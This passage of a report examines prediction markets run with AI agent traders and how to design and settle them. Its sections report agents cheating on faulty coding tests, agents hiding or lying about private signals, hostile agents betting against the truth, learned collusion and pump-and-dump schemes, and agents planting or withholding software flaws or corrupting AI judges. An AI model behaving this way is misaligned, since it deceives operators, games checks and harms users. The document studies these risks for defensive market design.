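Galanis instructed the agents in half of the prompts to maximize their profit from the current turn, and in the other half to maximize their total profit and consider how a trade would affect other agents' beliefs. He found no detectable difference in accuracy. Allowing public messages made no detectable difference either, nor did giving each agent more turns.

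Some of these null results are more informative than others. The experiment could have detected a change in average logarithmic error of at least about 0.8 nats from messages and about 2 nats from longer trading. It could rule out large effects of the strategic instructions but not small ones. The opening price had no clear effect on average. In the very hard markets, however, the worst failures were more severe when the opening price was closer to the truth.

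In another 1,728 markets, the prompts included a summary of what had and hadn't worked in the first wave. Accuracy did not improve.

Theory also predicts that strategic traders will eventually reveal their information, but the agents' messages suggest a simpler reason for the null result. Each agent wrote a private explanation that it could read on later turns, and in some markets it also wrote a public comment. The explanations averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40. Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Agents hid more in the harder markets. They also hid more after reading in the summary of earlier results that public comments did not affect accuracy.

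The agents revealed more about their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible market lengths. This held in round 6 even when the market had nine rounds and the agent speaking would trade again. An agent that plans ahead would hide its signal while it still expects to trade and could reveal it safely on its last turn. But the first and second agents showed little or no increase in honesty on their own last turns. The strategic instructions barely changed these results.

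An operator therefore shouldn't assume that agents will delay or bluff as equilibrium theory predicts, and shouldn't treat their comments as evidence. Agents that plan better might behave differently. The analysis of messages covers only the January models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small open models.

### What newer models improved

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the results with those of the four January teams that scored highest on an index of general model capability. A price counts as close if it is within 0.10 of the correct value, and as confidently wrong if it is more than 0.90 away.

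| Final price | Strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: close | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium: close | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard: close | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard: close | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Very hard: near 0.50 | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Very hard: confidently wrong | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets were confidently wrong. More capable models mostly replaced these errors with prices near 0.50. This is safer for the operator and cheap, since a market that closes at its opening price costs nothing. But the operator can't tell from a price of 0.50 whether the agents know nothing or have failed to combine what they know.

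Capability was also related to profit. In the January markets, a one-point rise in an agent's own index score was associated with about £14 more profit, while a one-point rise in the average score of the agents in its market was associated with £11 less. Markets with higher average scores had fewer extreme errors, but there was no clear effect on the median market's error.

The large cash balances made extreme errors easy. At b = £100, an agent with £1,000 can move the price from 0.50 to 0.99998 in one trade. In the software market, $1 examinations stop being profitable at 0.97, so a price of 0.999 suggests that an agent either has decisive evidence, such as an actual flaw, or is overconfident. The operator could pay another agent to help find out which.

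This experiment used the right market maker, but its agents were given perfectly accurate signals and had no interests outside the market. It tests whether agents can combine information, but not whether a subsidy will persuade them to look for it.

### Why ten copies count as 1.4 forecasters

Begin and colleagues measured how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. They recorded whether each agent was right or wrong on 50 questions, then calculated the correlation between each pair of agents' records. A correlation of 1 means two agents are wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 means their mistakes overlap only by chance.

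The errors of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.70. If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions, they will both be wrong on 9% of questions when their errors are independent, but on about 24% when the correlation is 0.70.

The formula for the effective number of forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance v, the average of N errors has variance

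v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The average of M independent errors has variance v/M, and setting the two equal gives the formula for M.

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 therefore count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so even a million such agents would count as only 1.43.

Begin and colleagues report that the ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. They describe this market as all honest, but their results table lists the same 67.6% for nine honest agents and one hostile one. Two sets of all-honest markets scored 68.0% and 70.4%. None of these results differs clearly from 70.2%, so it is safer to conclude that the nine extra copies brought no measurable benefit than that they did harm.

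Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimization, a training step that pushes a model toward the answers that people or other models prefer. In the Tulu 3 family of open models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the accuracy lost by avoiding this kind of training could outweigh the benefit of more varied errors.

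More random sampling also helps only up to a point. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 cut Llama's correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%. The formula treats random mistakes as independence, so an operator also has to check accuracy.

Giving each agent a different role, such as skeptic or subject expert, worked better. It reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% instead of 70.4%, but that difference could be due to chance. An operator can assign roles to agents it runs itself, but it doesn't control the prompts of outsiders' agents.

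These were small models answering questions about popular misconceptions, which required no research and no prediction of future events. They also followed a fixed betting rule that is not optimal in an LMSR. Begin and colleagues did not derive the effective number from market prices. The number is a useful warning about agents that share errors, but the errors of agents that gather different evidence about a software package might overlap less.

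### Markets and debates with hostile agents

Begin and colleagues then told some of the agents to identify the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which agents gave an answer with reasons, read each other's responses and answered again. Hostile agents in the debate argued for the answer they thought was wrong.

| Hostile agents out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
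|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. With nine hostile agents, the market clearly did better. It was still right only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so the operator would have learned little from it.

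The market probably held up partly because agents kept their winnings from one question to the next. Hostile agents that bet against the truth lost money and so had less influence on later questions, while honest agents gained. A market on a single 90-day question doesn't have this protection. Hostile agents also sometimes misidentified the truth, and then betting against their own answer meant betting on the correct one.

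A second test is less encouraging than it looks. Hostile agents skipped a bet whenever the correct answer's price was already above 0.65. Market accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight hostile agents, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues say the attackers deterred themselves because overturning a high price is expensive.

But the researchers programmed the agents to give up. The company protecting a $1 million contract would keep trading, because its losses in the market are small compared with what it could gain from the contract. The skipping rule also used the correct answer, which nobody has while a forecasting question is open. It blocked many harmful trades but allowed some in which a confused attacker bet on the truth, which may be why these markets scored higher than markets with only honest agents. Begin and colleagues call the result an upper bound, because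 their agents were overconfident and placed very large bets.

### Collusion that agents learn

Agents can also coordinate without anyone telling them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates informed traders that use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation and updates it after every trade. Yang's (2025) discussion slides on the paper describe the setting as an endlessly repeated version of Kyle's trading game, in which the price depends on the total of all orders.

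In that game, informed traders lose part of their profit by competing with each other. When one buys heavily on good news, the price rises and the others earn less. If they all hold back, they earn more over time, but the price carries less information. The simulated traders learned to hold back without communicating.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways the programs learned to hold back. When there was little random trading, they learned that aggressive trades could push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade aggressively too, which made holding back more profitable. When there was a lot of random trading, they had some bad luck with aggressive trades and stopped trying them. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that behavior without agreement or intent is not collusion, but the price is less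 informative either way.

Traders would gain little from the first mechanism in a single LMSR market. A group earns what one trader would earn from the same trades, so it does best by moving the price all the way to its shared belief. Colluding agents could still delay the forecast, since they wouldn't be racing each other to trade. Paying less for late trades would discourage this.

Learning from bad luck could be a problem in any market. An agent that correctly moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 still loses $160.94 one time in ten. If it learns from a few such losses, it may become too cautious and stop trading before the price reaches its own estimate.

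Goldstein argues that simulations with AI traders carry over to real markets more easily than experiments with people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. But the results depend on the type of algorithm. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well, while language models had more varied beliefs and coordinated less. Language models trading on a software question might therefore be less prone to this kind of collusion.

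### Price swings and herds

In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs that plan ahead. After good news, the programs bought together and pushed the price above its true value. They then sold to investors who buy because the price has risen. Goldstein reports that the programs learned to do this without communicating.

The LMSR does not prevent this scheme if other agents follow the price. Suppose some agents spend $91.63 to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.80. Other agents mistake the rise for evidence and push the price to 0.90. The first group can now sell all its shares for $112.39, making a sure profit of $20.76 and leaving the followers with the risk. The sale lowers the price only to 0.69, which gives the operator a misleading forecast because nobody has learned anything about the package.

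*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models agents in a constant-product market where some traders always follow the last price move. Profit-seeking agents do better by joining these traders than by trading against them. You can't detect this herding from volatility and trading volume, because both can be the same in a market full of traders who reverse each move.

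In Aldridge's model, agents close each position one period after opening it, and the asset never pays out, whereas a forecasting contract pays out when its question is settled. If a herd has pushed the price from a correct 0.50 to 0.80, an agent that moves it back to 0.50 and holds its shares until settlement earns $22.31 on average at b = $100. An agent that wants its money back the next day may still prefer to follow the herd.

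Aldridge also gives a test for herding, which counts how often the price moves in the same direction as it did the time before. If herding affects prices as much as news typically does, 27 moves are enough to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below 5%. If the effect is half as large, 108 moves are needed. In the software market, repeated moves in one direction could also mean that cautious or poorly funded agents are correcting the price slowly, so a positive result is only a reason to investigate further.

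*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026), a study of manipulator agents, is less useful to an operator. Its agents trained on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, and the "manipulator" was an agent with a bonus for trading often. Of the three types of agent tested, it had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but also the longest. The results came from one training run per setup and visual inspection of charts. Each agent trained alone, and its trades could not move the price, so the study cannot show what a manipulator does to a forecast. The bonus does resemble the volume rewards that encourage agents to buy and sell for no useful reason.

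It is unclear whether language models will follow a misleading price. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. None of the studies it reviewed recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

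### Cheating in teams of agents

The wording of the rules can also make agents more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so agents that did this were cheating. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

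When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of team experiments, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

From the second round on, agents in teams could open a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests, so agents could copy a cheat that had worked for a teammate. Imitation cannot explain the cheating in the first round, because the file was still empty.

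Coding teams are very different from a forecasting market, where agents compete and their owners write most of their instructions. But a market operator still publishes rules, and it should not tell agents that any trade the system accepts is allowed. It usually publishes a trading history too, so if one account profits from a loophole in the sign-up credits, others can see how. The operator should close the loophole, because canceling that account's winnings alone would leave it open to the others.

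### What the operator should change

Mixing model families helps with shared errors, but less than the number of agents suggests. Begin and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. The table applies these figures to forty agents.

| Forty agents | Average correlation | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 0.68 | 1.5 |
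| Twenty on each of two models | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Ten on each of four models | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| All on different models | 0.40 | 2.4 |

Begin and colleagues put a mix of Llama and Qwen2.5 at about 2.3 effective forecasters. The formula gives roughly the same figure for ten agents if each runs on a different model. With five Llama and five Qwen2.5 agents, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, and the formula gives about 1.8. Four agents on four different models also give about 1.8, so an operator that pays for research directly gets as much independence from these four agents as from forty split between two models.

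An outsider can lie about which model it uses, so the operator should measure error correlation itself. It could ask every account the same 50 questions and compare their mistakes. The questions should be recently settled, because agents may remember older answers from training. Paying for the answers with a proper scoring rule would discourage agents from answering randomly to look independent. With 50 questions, the standard error for one pair is roughly 0.07 when the correlation is 0.70 and 0.12 when it is 0.40. This precision is enough to spot groups of similar accounts, but not to rank every pair by correlation.

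The operator can then judge agreement by the effective number of forecasters instead of the number of accounts. Suppose thirty of the forty agents say that the package has a critical flaw and ten say it doesn't, and each is right two times in three. If their errors were independent, the odds in favor of a flaw would be about a million to one. If the forty agents count as 1.5 forecasters, scaling down the evidence in proportion gives a probability of about 0.63, slightly less than the 0.67 that a single examination would justify.

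The market price can exaggerate agreement in the same way. Suppose five honest copies of one model reach the same result. If each copy treats the price as independent evidence and then adds its own result, the price can mislead the operator as badly as if one owner had traded from five accounts. Before acting on a price that implies high confidence, the operator should check whether the accounts that moved it tend to make different errors.

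## Settling the question when traders can influence the answer

A scoring rule pays agents for predicting a judge's ruling, which may differ from what happened. In the software market, the judge decides whether a reported flaw counts as critical, and can make a mistake or take a bribe. Some agents may also be able to change what happens to the package itself.

### How settlement errors move the price

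Suppose the judge rules wrongly with probability e, whichever answer is true. An agent that believes the probability of a flaw report is p expects yes-shares to pay with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p,

and it earns most by moving the price there instead of to p.

| Chance of a wrong ruling | Best price for an agent that believes 0.90 | Highest price any belief justifies | Smallest b for the first $1 examination |
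|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | $17.66 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.98 | $19.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | $21.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | $27.79 |
| 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.83 | $40.99 |

An operator that knows the judge's error rate e can recover the agents' belief as (price − e)/(1 − 2e), but it still needs a larger subsidy because unreliable rulings make research less profitable. A judge that errs 10% of the time raises the b needed for the first examination by more than half.

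A judge's errors distort forecasts of rare events most. If the true probability is 0.02 and the judge errs 5% of the time, the best price is 0.068, more than three times too high. The judge may also make one kind of error more often than the other. If it misses 10% of real flaws but reports a nonexistent one only 1% of the time, the best price for a trader who believes the probability is 0.90 is 0.81.

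All this assumes that agents can't tell which rulings will be wrong. If the judge is a publicly available AI model, an agent can run it on the likely evidence before trading. The agent may then earn more by studying the judge than by studying the package.

### What a bribable judge is worth

With an honest judge, the package's seller expects to lose $19.27 by pushing an accurate price from 0.80 to 0.50 at b = $100. If the seller can bribe the judge to rule "no", the same trade is certain to earn $91.63, minus the bribe. The attack is then cheaper than with an honest judge as long as the bribe is below $110.90.

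Someone with no stake in the package could profit too. Pushing the price from 0.80 almost to zero and then getting the judge to rule "no" earns close to $160.94, or b ln(1/(1 − p)) for a starting price p. The operator still loses no more than $69.31, and the rest comes from the honest agents who had raised the price. A larger b makes an ordinary push more expensive but increases the reward for corrupting the judge in the same proportion. Control of a judge who settles 1,000 such markets, all priced at 0.80, is worth about $161,000.

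The seller may not need to pay the bribe. If agents think there is a 37.5% chance that it has bought a "no" ruling, they will lower the price from 0.80 to 0.50.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how Polymarket settles many of its questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote on the answer, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens. The design relies on a controlling share of the tokens costing more than anyone could gain from false rulings, counting every market the same voters could settle falsely and any stakes outside those markets.

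### Traders who can cause the event

An agent that finds a critical flaw while the price is 0.50 can buy yes-shares until the price reaches 0.99, report the flaw and gain $68.31. The report lets the package's users protect themselves. But an agent that plants a flaw and then reports it can earn the same amount.

An agent that makes the answer yes can earn at most b ln(1/p), where p is the price of yes before it trades. If planting a flaw costs $50 in effort and risk, doing so is profitable at any price below 0.61 when b is $100, but only below 0.16 when b is $27.40. The operator can remove this incentive by counting only flaws that were already in the package when the market opened.

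Delay is harder to prevent. An agent that has found a flaw can buy no-shares and keep quiet until day 91, leaving users exposed. Its plan fails if anyone else reports a flaw before then. Payment rules that never reward harmful actions exist, but in the worst case their cost relative to ordinary rules grows in proportion to the number of agents.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyzes what happens when traders on both sides can affect the event. In its example, a company's employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Each trader chooses a position and an amount of costly effort, which raises or lowers the log-odds of success. Traders work toward the outcome they bet on, so some of their efforts cancel out and are wasted.

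The efforts usually don't cancel completely. For the risk-averse traders in the model, the condition for the best effort simplifies to

marginal cost of effort = risk tolerance × (trader's belief − price).

If two equally cautious traders have final beliefs of 0.40 and 0.10, the model's price is 0.21. That is 19 points from the optimist's belief and 11 from the pessimist's, so the optimist works harder and the event becomes more likely. When the price is above 0.50, the pessimist works harder. The net effort therefore pushes the probability toward 0.50, though never past it with two such traders.

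In this model the price still reflects all the traders' information, including the effect of their efforts to influence the outcome, so the operator gets a sound forecast of an event that its own market has altered. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that each trader takes the price as given, which fits a large crowd better than a market where one agent's order moves the price by 40 cents.

### When the judges can trade

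The conflict is more direct if the traders also decide the answer. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two people, Alice and Bob, who each have some evidence. Each may trade once in a scoring-rule market, and then both vote. A share pays the average of the two votes, so it pays 50 cents if they disagree. Bob sometimes doesn't trade, in which case he votes honestly.

Suppose Alice and Bob are reviewers who decide whether a flaw is critical, and the market opens at 0.50 with b = $100. Alice buys yes-shares until the price is 0.80. Bob can then raise the price to 1 and vote yes, or lower it to 0.50 and vote no, and he earns $22.31 either way. If Alice had pushed the price any higher, he would have preferred to vote no. At 0.80 he votes yes with her, and she earns $47.00. Together they take the operator's whole $69.31, and neither vote has to reflect the evidence.

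Chakraborty and Das prove that the game has two kinds of equilibrium, and that the chance of Bob staying out determines which one occurs. If he is likely enough to stay out, Alice can't count on his help, so she moves the price to her honest expectation of the average vote, and her trade usually reveals what she saw. Otherwise they collude as above. If each reviewer's evidence is right two times in three, the LMSR formula gives a threshold of a 90% chance that Bob stays out, so they collude even if he trades only one time in eight. If the evidence is right nine times in ten, the threshold rises to 96%.

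The model covers only two traders, but it gives little support to the idea that a few honest voters will keep the others honest. An operator should bar judges from trading, although it can't enforce this against judges who trade through other people's accounts.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Its payout depended on a single price reading that combined data from many exchanges. A trader could buy the cheaper side of the contract and then buy or sell enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to make that side win.

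In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) examined 16,073 of these contracts from the first two months. They classed 1,613 as manipulated because net Bitcoin orders on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds were at least about 16 times the typical amount for a ten-second interval earlier in the same contract. In those contracts, a side priced at 90 cents or more lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% of the time in the other contracts.

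A group of 821 wallets made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues chose these wallets partly because they had profited from such contracts, so the total may include some luck. But the same wallets roughly broke even on the other contracts, making $6 per contract, compared with $5,096 per manipulated contract.

Real news is unlikely to be the main explanation for the large late orders, because part of the price movement reversed within seconds and the pattern largely vanished when Polymarket changed the settlement rule. From mid-August 2026, Polymarket compared 60-second average prices instead of single readings, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. Equally large late orders against a 90-cent favorite then succeeded 2.5% of the time, close to the normal 2.0%. Wallets that had been earning $3,168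 per manipulated contract just before the change earned $6 after it. Fifteen-minute contracts had shown little manipulation even with a single price reading.

The software market could copy the averaging rule by counting a flaw only if its critical rating still stands 30 days after publication, so a false report would have to withstand a month of scrutiny to count.

### Forecasts that guide the operator's own decision

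The operator can settle the software question whether or not it keeps using the package. But it can settle the question "If we use this package, will it cause an outage here within 90 days?" only if it uses the package. To choose between packages A and B, it could run a decision market, in which it opens a market on each package, picks the one with the lower forecast probability of an outage and cancels all bets on the other.

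Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, point out that canceling these bets gives experts a reason to mislead the operator. Suppose package B has an accurate price of 0.25. Package A is at 0.50, but one agent knows that 0.30 is right. If the agent only corrects A's price, the operator chooses B, cancels the bets on A and pays the agent nothing. The agent can instead lower A to 0.30 and raise B to 0.35 just before the decision. The operator then chooses A, and the agent expects to earn $8.23 at b = $100. It loses nothing on its false trade on B, because the operator cancels that bet. The seller of package A could use the same false trade to get A chosen, and would also lose nothing on it if the attack succeeded.

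The operator can fix this by choosing at random, with published probabilities that may depend on the final prices, and dividing every trader's profit or loss by the probability of the option chosen. If the operator picks the better-looking package 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, it multiplies profits and losses by about 1.05 when it picks the better-looking package and by 20 when it picks the other. A bet on the less likely option counts only one time in twenty, but for twenty times as much, so its average value is the same as if it always counted. Influencing the choice no longer helps the agent, and its false trade on B now costs it $2.32 on average. The scheme fails if any option has no chance of being chosen, because bets on that option would never count.

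This has several drawbacks. The operator must use the worse-looking package 5% of the time, and agents must believe that it will. The operator's maximum loss rises from $69.31 to $1,386. An agent that wants to move a price from 0.50 to 0.90 must be able to cover a loss of $3,219. Cutting b to $5 would restore the original cap, but the first $1 examination would then earn only 28 cents. Using the worse-looking package only 1% of the time reduces the harm but raises the multiplier to 100.

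*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a later article by the same researchers, also considers asking a single expert to recommend an action. The operator could pay that expert a small share of whatever the decision earns, which requires no random choice. This gives up the other agents' information, and it fails if the expert has a larger stake elsewhere. Where possible, the operator should ask a question that it can settle no matter which action it chooses.

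### Panels of AI judges

An operator with 1,000 questions may want software to settle them. Kota tested this on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled, treating Kalshi's rulings as correct. For each question, three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same web sources, up to ten in all, and answered yes or no with a confidence score.

| Method | Correct rulings |
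|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

Voting added only about a point because the models often made the same mistakes. The debating models were already less accurate in the first round, before they had read anything from each other. Kota attributes debate's seven-point drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but by his own counts the models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a difference far too small to explain the drop.

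The panel was much better at showing which rulings to trust. On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.87% of the time. When they agreed with lower confidence, accuracy fell to 75%, and when they disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An operator could accept the confident, unanimous rulings and pay people to settle the rest. Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions, so accuracy may be somewhat lower on new ones, though stronger models may do better.

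Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on companies. In several of the errors Kota describes, the models ruled "no" because their sources didn't mention an event that had happened. A panel could miss an obscure flaw report for the same reason.

Nobody in the test tried to fool the judges, but a panel that reads the web depends on honest publishers. The package's seller, for example, could post pages that deny or reclassify a flaw. The operator can reduce this risk by naming the permitted sources before trading starts.

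### Markets that settle on evidence

Some questions never get an outside answer, such as which of two AI models is better at reviewing code. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying agents for evidence as well as trades. The market is an LMSR whose b falls as good evidence accumulates. An agent that submits evidence without changing the forecast earns, on average, the fall in b times the entropy of the forecast. Evidence that lowers b from $100 to $90 earns an average of $6.93 when the price is 0.50 and $1.35 when it is 0.97. The operator's maximum loss stays at $69.31.

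If the answer becomes known from outside the market, agents do best by submitting all their evidence and reporting their true beliefs. If it doesn't, the market settles the question using the submitted evidence. Once it has a fixed number of items, K, it calculates the share that supports each answer and draws the winner at random, with better-supported answers more likely to win. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is.

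The randomness limits what an agent can gain by hiding evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that an agent with m of the K items can shift the chances of the possible answers by at most m/(τK) in total. For a yes/no question, an agent with 10 of 100 items can therefore change the chance of a yes by at most 5 percentage points when τ is 1. But with τ at 1, evidence that favors yes by four to one produces a yes only 65% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises this to 99.8%, but it also raises the agent's maximum influence from 5 percentage points to 50.

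The proof covers agents that withhold evidence but not those that fabricate it. To handle fabrication, the design needs an honest and competent judge to reject false, irrelevant or duplicate items. Hossain and colleagues use an AI model as the judge. Anyone who disagrees with its decision can stake money on a challenge, which the same model considers. The researchers chose not to use traders as judges because traders hold positions that the decisions could affect, and they acknowledge that the AI judge is a central point of failure.

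### Markets that settle on the last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's self-resolving market has a fixed probability of ending after each report. It pays the last few agents a flat fee and pays the others according to how well their reports predicted the final report, so it needs no outside answer or judge.

The final agent has seen the earlier reports and has its own evidence. Suppose Alice examines the software package, using a test that is right two times in three, and gets a yes. If the final agent's examination also gives a yes, which has a probability of 5/9, it will report 0.80. Otherwise it will report 0.50. On average, Alice expects a final report of 0.67, which is also her own belief, so she predicts the final report best by reporting her belief truthfully.

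Alice could try to mislead the final agent by reporting 0.67, as though her examination had given a yes, when it gave a no. With b = $100 and an opening price of 0.50, she expects to earn $3.35 from this lie and $5.66 from an honest report. The lie earns less because the final agent's own evidence tends to contradict it.

If the final agent has no evidence and repeats the last price, Alice can report 0.99 and earn $63.71 regardless of the truth. So although honest reporting is an equilibrium, the design needs later agents that are honest and have their own evidence. Forty copies of one model could confirm each other's mistakes, and an owner with many accounts has a good chance of controlling the final report, with no later event to expose either problem.

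### Checks before funding a question

1. Write down exactly what counts as a yes. For the software question, this could be a severity score of at least 9.0 in a named public database, for a flaw in the version available on opening day. Say what happens if the database is late or changes the score.
2. Have the judge settle past questions with known answers, and measure wrong yes and no rulings separately. With 200 questions and a 5% error rate, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Use the result when setting b and reading the price.
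3. Add up what a false ruling could earn across every market the judge settles, and include outside stakes. If that exceeds the cost of corrupting the judge, use separate judges or fewer markets. Stop trading before the answer becomes obvious, since reversing a price of 0.99 pays up to $460.52 at b = $100.
4. List who could cause, prevent or delay the event. Compare their costs with b ln(1/p) for a yes and b ln(1/(1 − p)) for a no, using the most tempting price the market is likely to reach. Don't fund the question if the market could pay someone to do serious harm.
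5. Check that the question will have an answer whichever way the operator decides. If it won't, set aside money for the larger losses and for sometimes choosing the worse option.
6. If only the participants can supply the answer, identify the people or models whose honesty the result depends on. An operator that already trusts them may do better to pay them for an answer directly.

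## Comparing the market with paying each agent separately

An operator could get forecasts from forty agents without a market by asking each one for a probability, paying each by a scoring rule and combining the answers itself. Whether this costs more than the market depends mainly on how much the agents' knowledge overlaps.

### What the same knowledge costs

Suppose the operator pays each of forty agents by the logarithmic rule with b = $100, set so that a report of 0.50 earns nothing. Each agent can earn up to $69.31, so the operator could owe $2,772.59 in total. If all forty agents share the same good evidence for a probability of 0.90, together they earn $1,472 on average. In the market, the first agent would move the price to 0.90 and earn $36.81 on average, leaving nothing for the other 39 to earn.

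But separate payments can use smaller stakes. An agent paid separately can cover the cost of a $1 examination at b = $17.66, no matter how many other agents have done one, whereas later agents in the market need a larger b. The table assumes that examinations are right two times in three. "Improvement" in the table is the average gain in logarithmic score over a forecast of 0.50, in nats.

| Method | Payment if errors are independent | Improvement | Payment if all results are identical | Improvement |
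|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, b = $27.40 | $9.43 | 0.344 | $1.55 | 0.057 |
| Market, b = $100 | $55.74 | 0.557 | $5.66 | 0.057 |
| Seven agents paid separately | $7.00 | 0.297 | $7.00 | 0.057 |
| Forty agents paid separately | $40.00 | 0.653 | $40.00 | 0.057 |

If the agents' errors are independent, paying them separately is better value. Forty agents paid separately cost less than the market at b = $100 and together provide more information. The operator could also hire agents one at a time and stop when the evidence reaches 0.89, which would match the smaller market's 0.344 nats for about $7.

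If the agents are paid separately but are copies that all reach the same result, the operator pays $40 for the information from one examination. One owner with forty accounts could collect the $40 after spending $1, and agents that coordinate their reports can make a sure profit. The market pays for the result only once, provided the copies recognize that the price already includes it. The operator's maximum loss is also lower in the market, at $18.99 for b = $27.40, compared with $490 for forty separate agents.

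### Combining separate answers

A simple average can badly understate what independent agents know. If 40 agents examine a question independently and 27 get a yes result, those 27 report 0.67 and the other 13 report 0.33. The average is 0.56, although the combined evidence favors yes by about 16,000 to 1. The operator must therefore measure how much the agents' errors overlap before choosing a formula for combining their reports.

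Averaging works even less well when each agent holds a different piece of the answer. In the example where Alice checks the client and Bob checks the server, both report within a point of 0.50 whatever the answer, so their average is also within a point of 0.50. In a market, the second trader can infer what the first one saw. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) ran a laboratory experiment in which each person had part of the information needed to calculate an asset's value. Double-auction prices clearly outperformed both the mean and the median of individual estimates.

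Paying each agent separately also has advantages. The operator can give more weight to agents with good track records, even if they have little money. Agents never see a market price, so they can't mistake a price change caused by a manipulator for evidence. They also don't need to know how to trade.

Agents paid separately may still need cash, because at b = $17.66 an agent that reports 0.67 owes $7.16 if the answer is no. The operator could add $7.16 to every payment so that such an agent never owes anything, but forty accounts with no information could then report 0.50 and collect $286 in total.

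With averaging, an attacker also needs more accounts, rather than more cash, to move the forecast further. If 39 honest agents report 0.80, one hostile account can lower a simple average only to 0.78, whereas in the market it could push the price as far as its cash allowed. An attacker with 15 of the 40 accounts could lower the average to 0.50. Because a simple average, unlike the market, weights every account equally, the operator would need to check identities.

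### Laboratory comparisons

Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, compared several ways of forecasting related yes/no variables. Some groups traded on one variable at a time. Others traded on combinations, either with a market maker or in a call market, which collects orders and fills them together. The experiment also used a scoring rule to score reports from individuals working alone, and tested two methods of merging those reports. One setting had three people and three variables, and the other had six people and eight variables, with 256 possible combinations.

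*The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, describes tests of the same kinds of market with students at Caltech. Both combinatorial markets outperformed the one that handled each event separately. Based on these results, the designers chose to use only the market maker for a planned US Defense Department market on the Middle East, partly because it works with any number of traders. The government canceled the project in July 2003, before the market opened.

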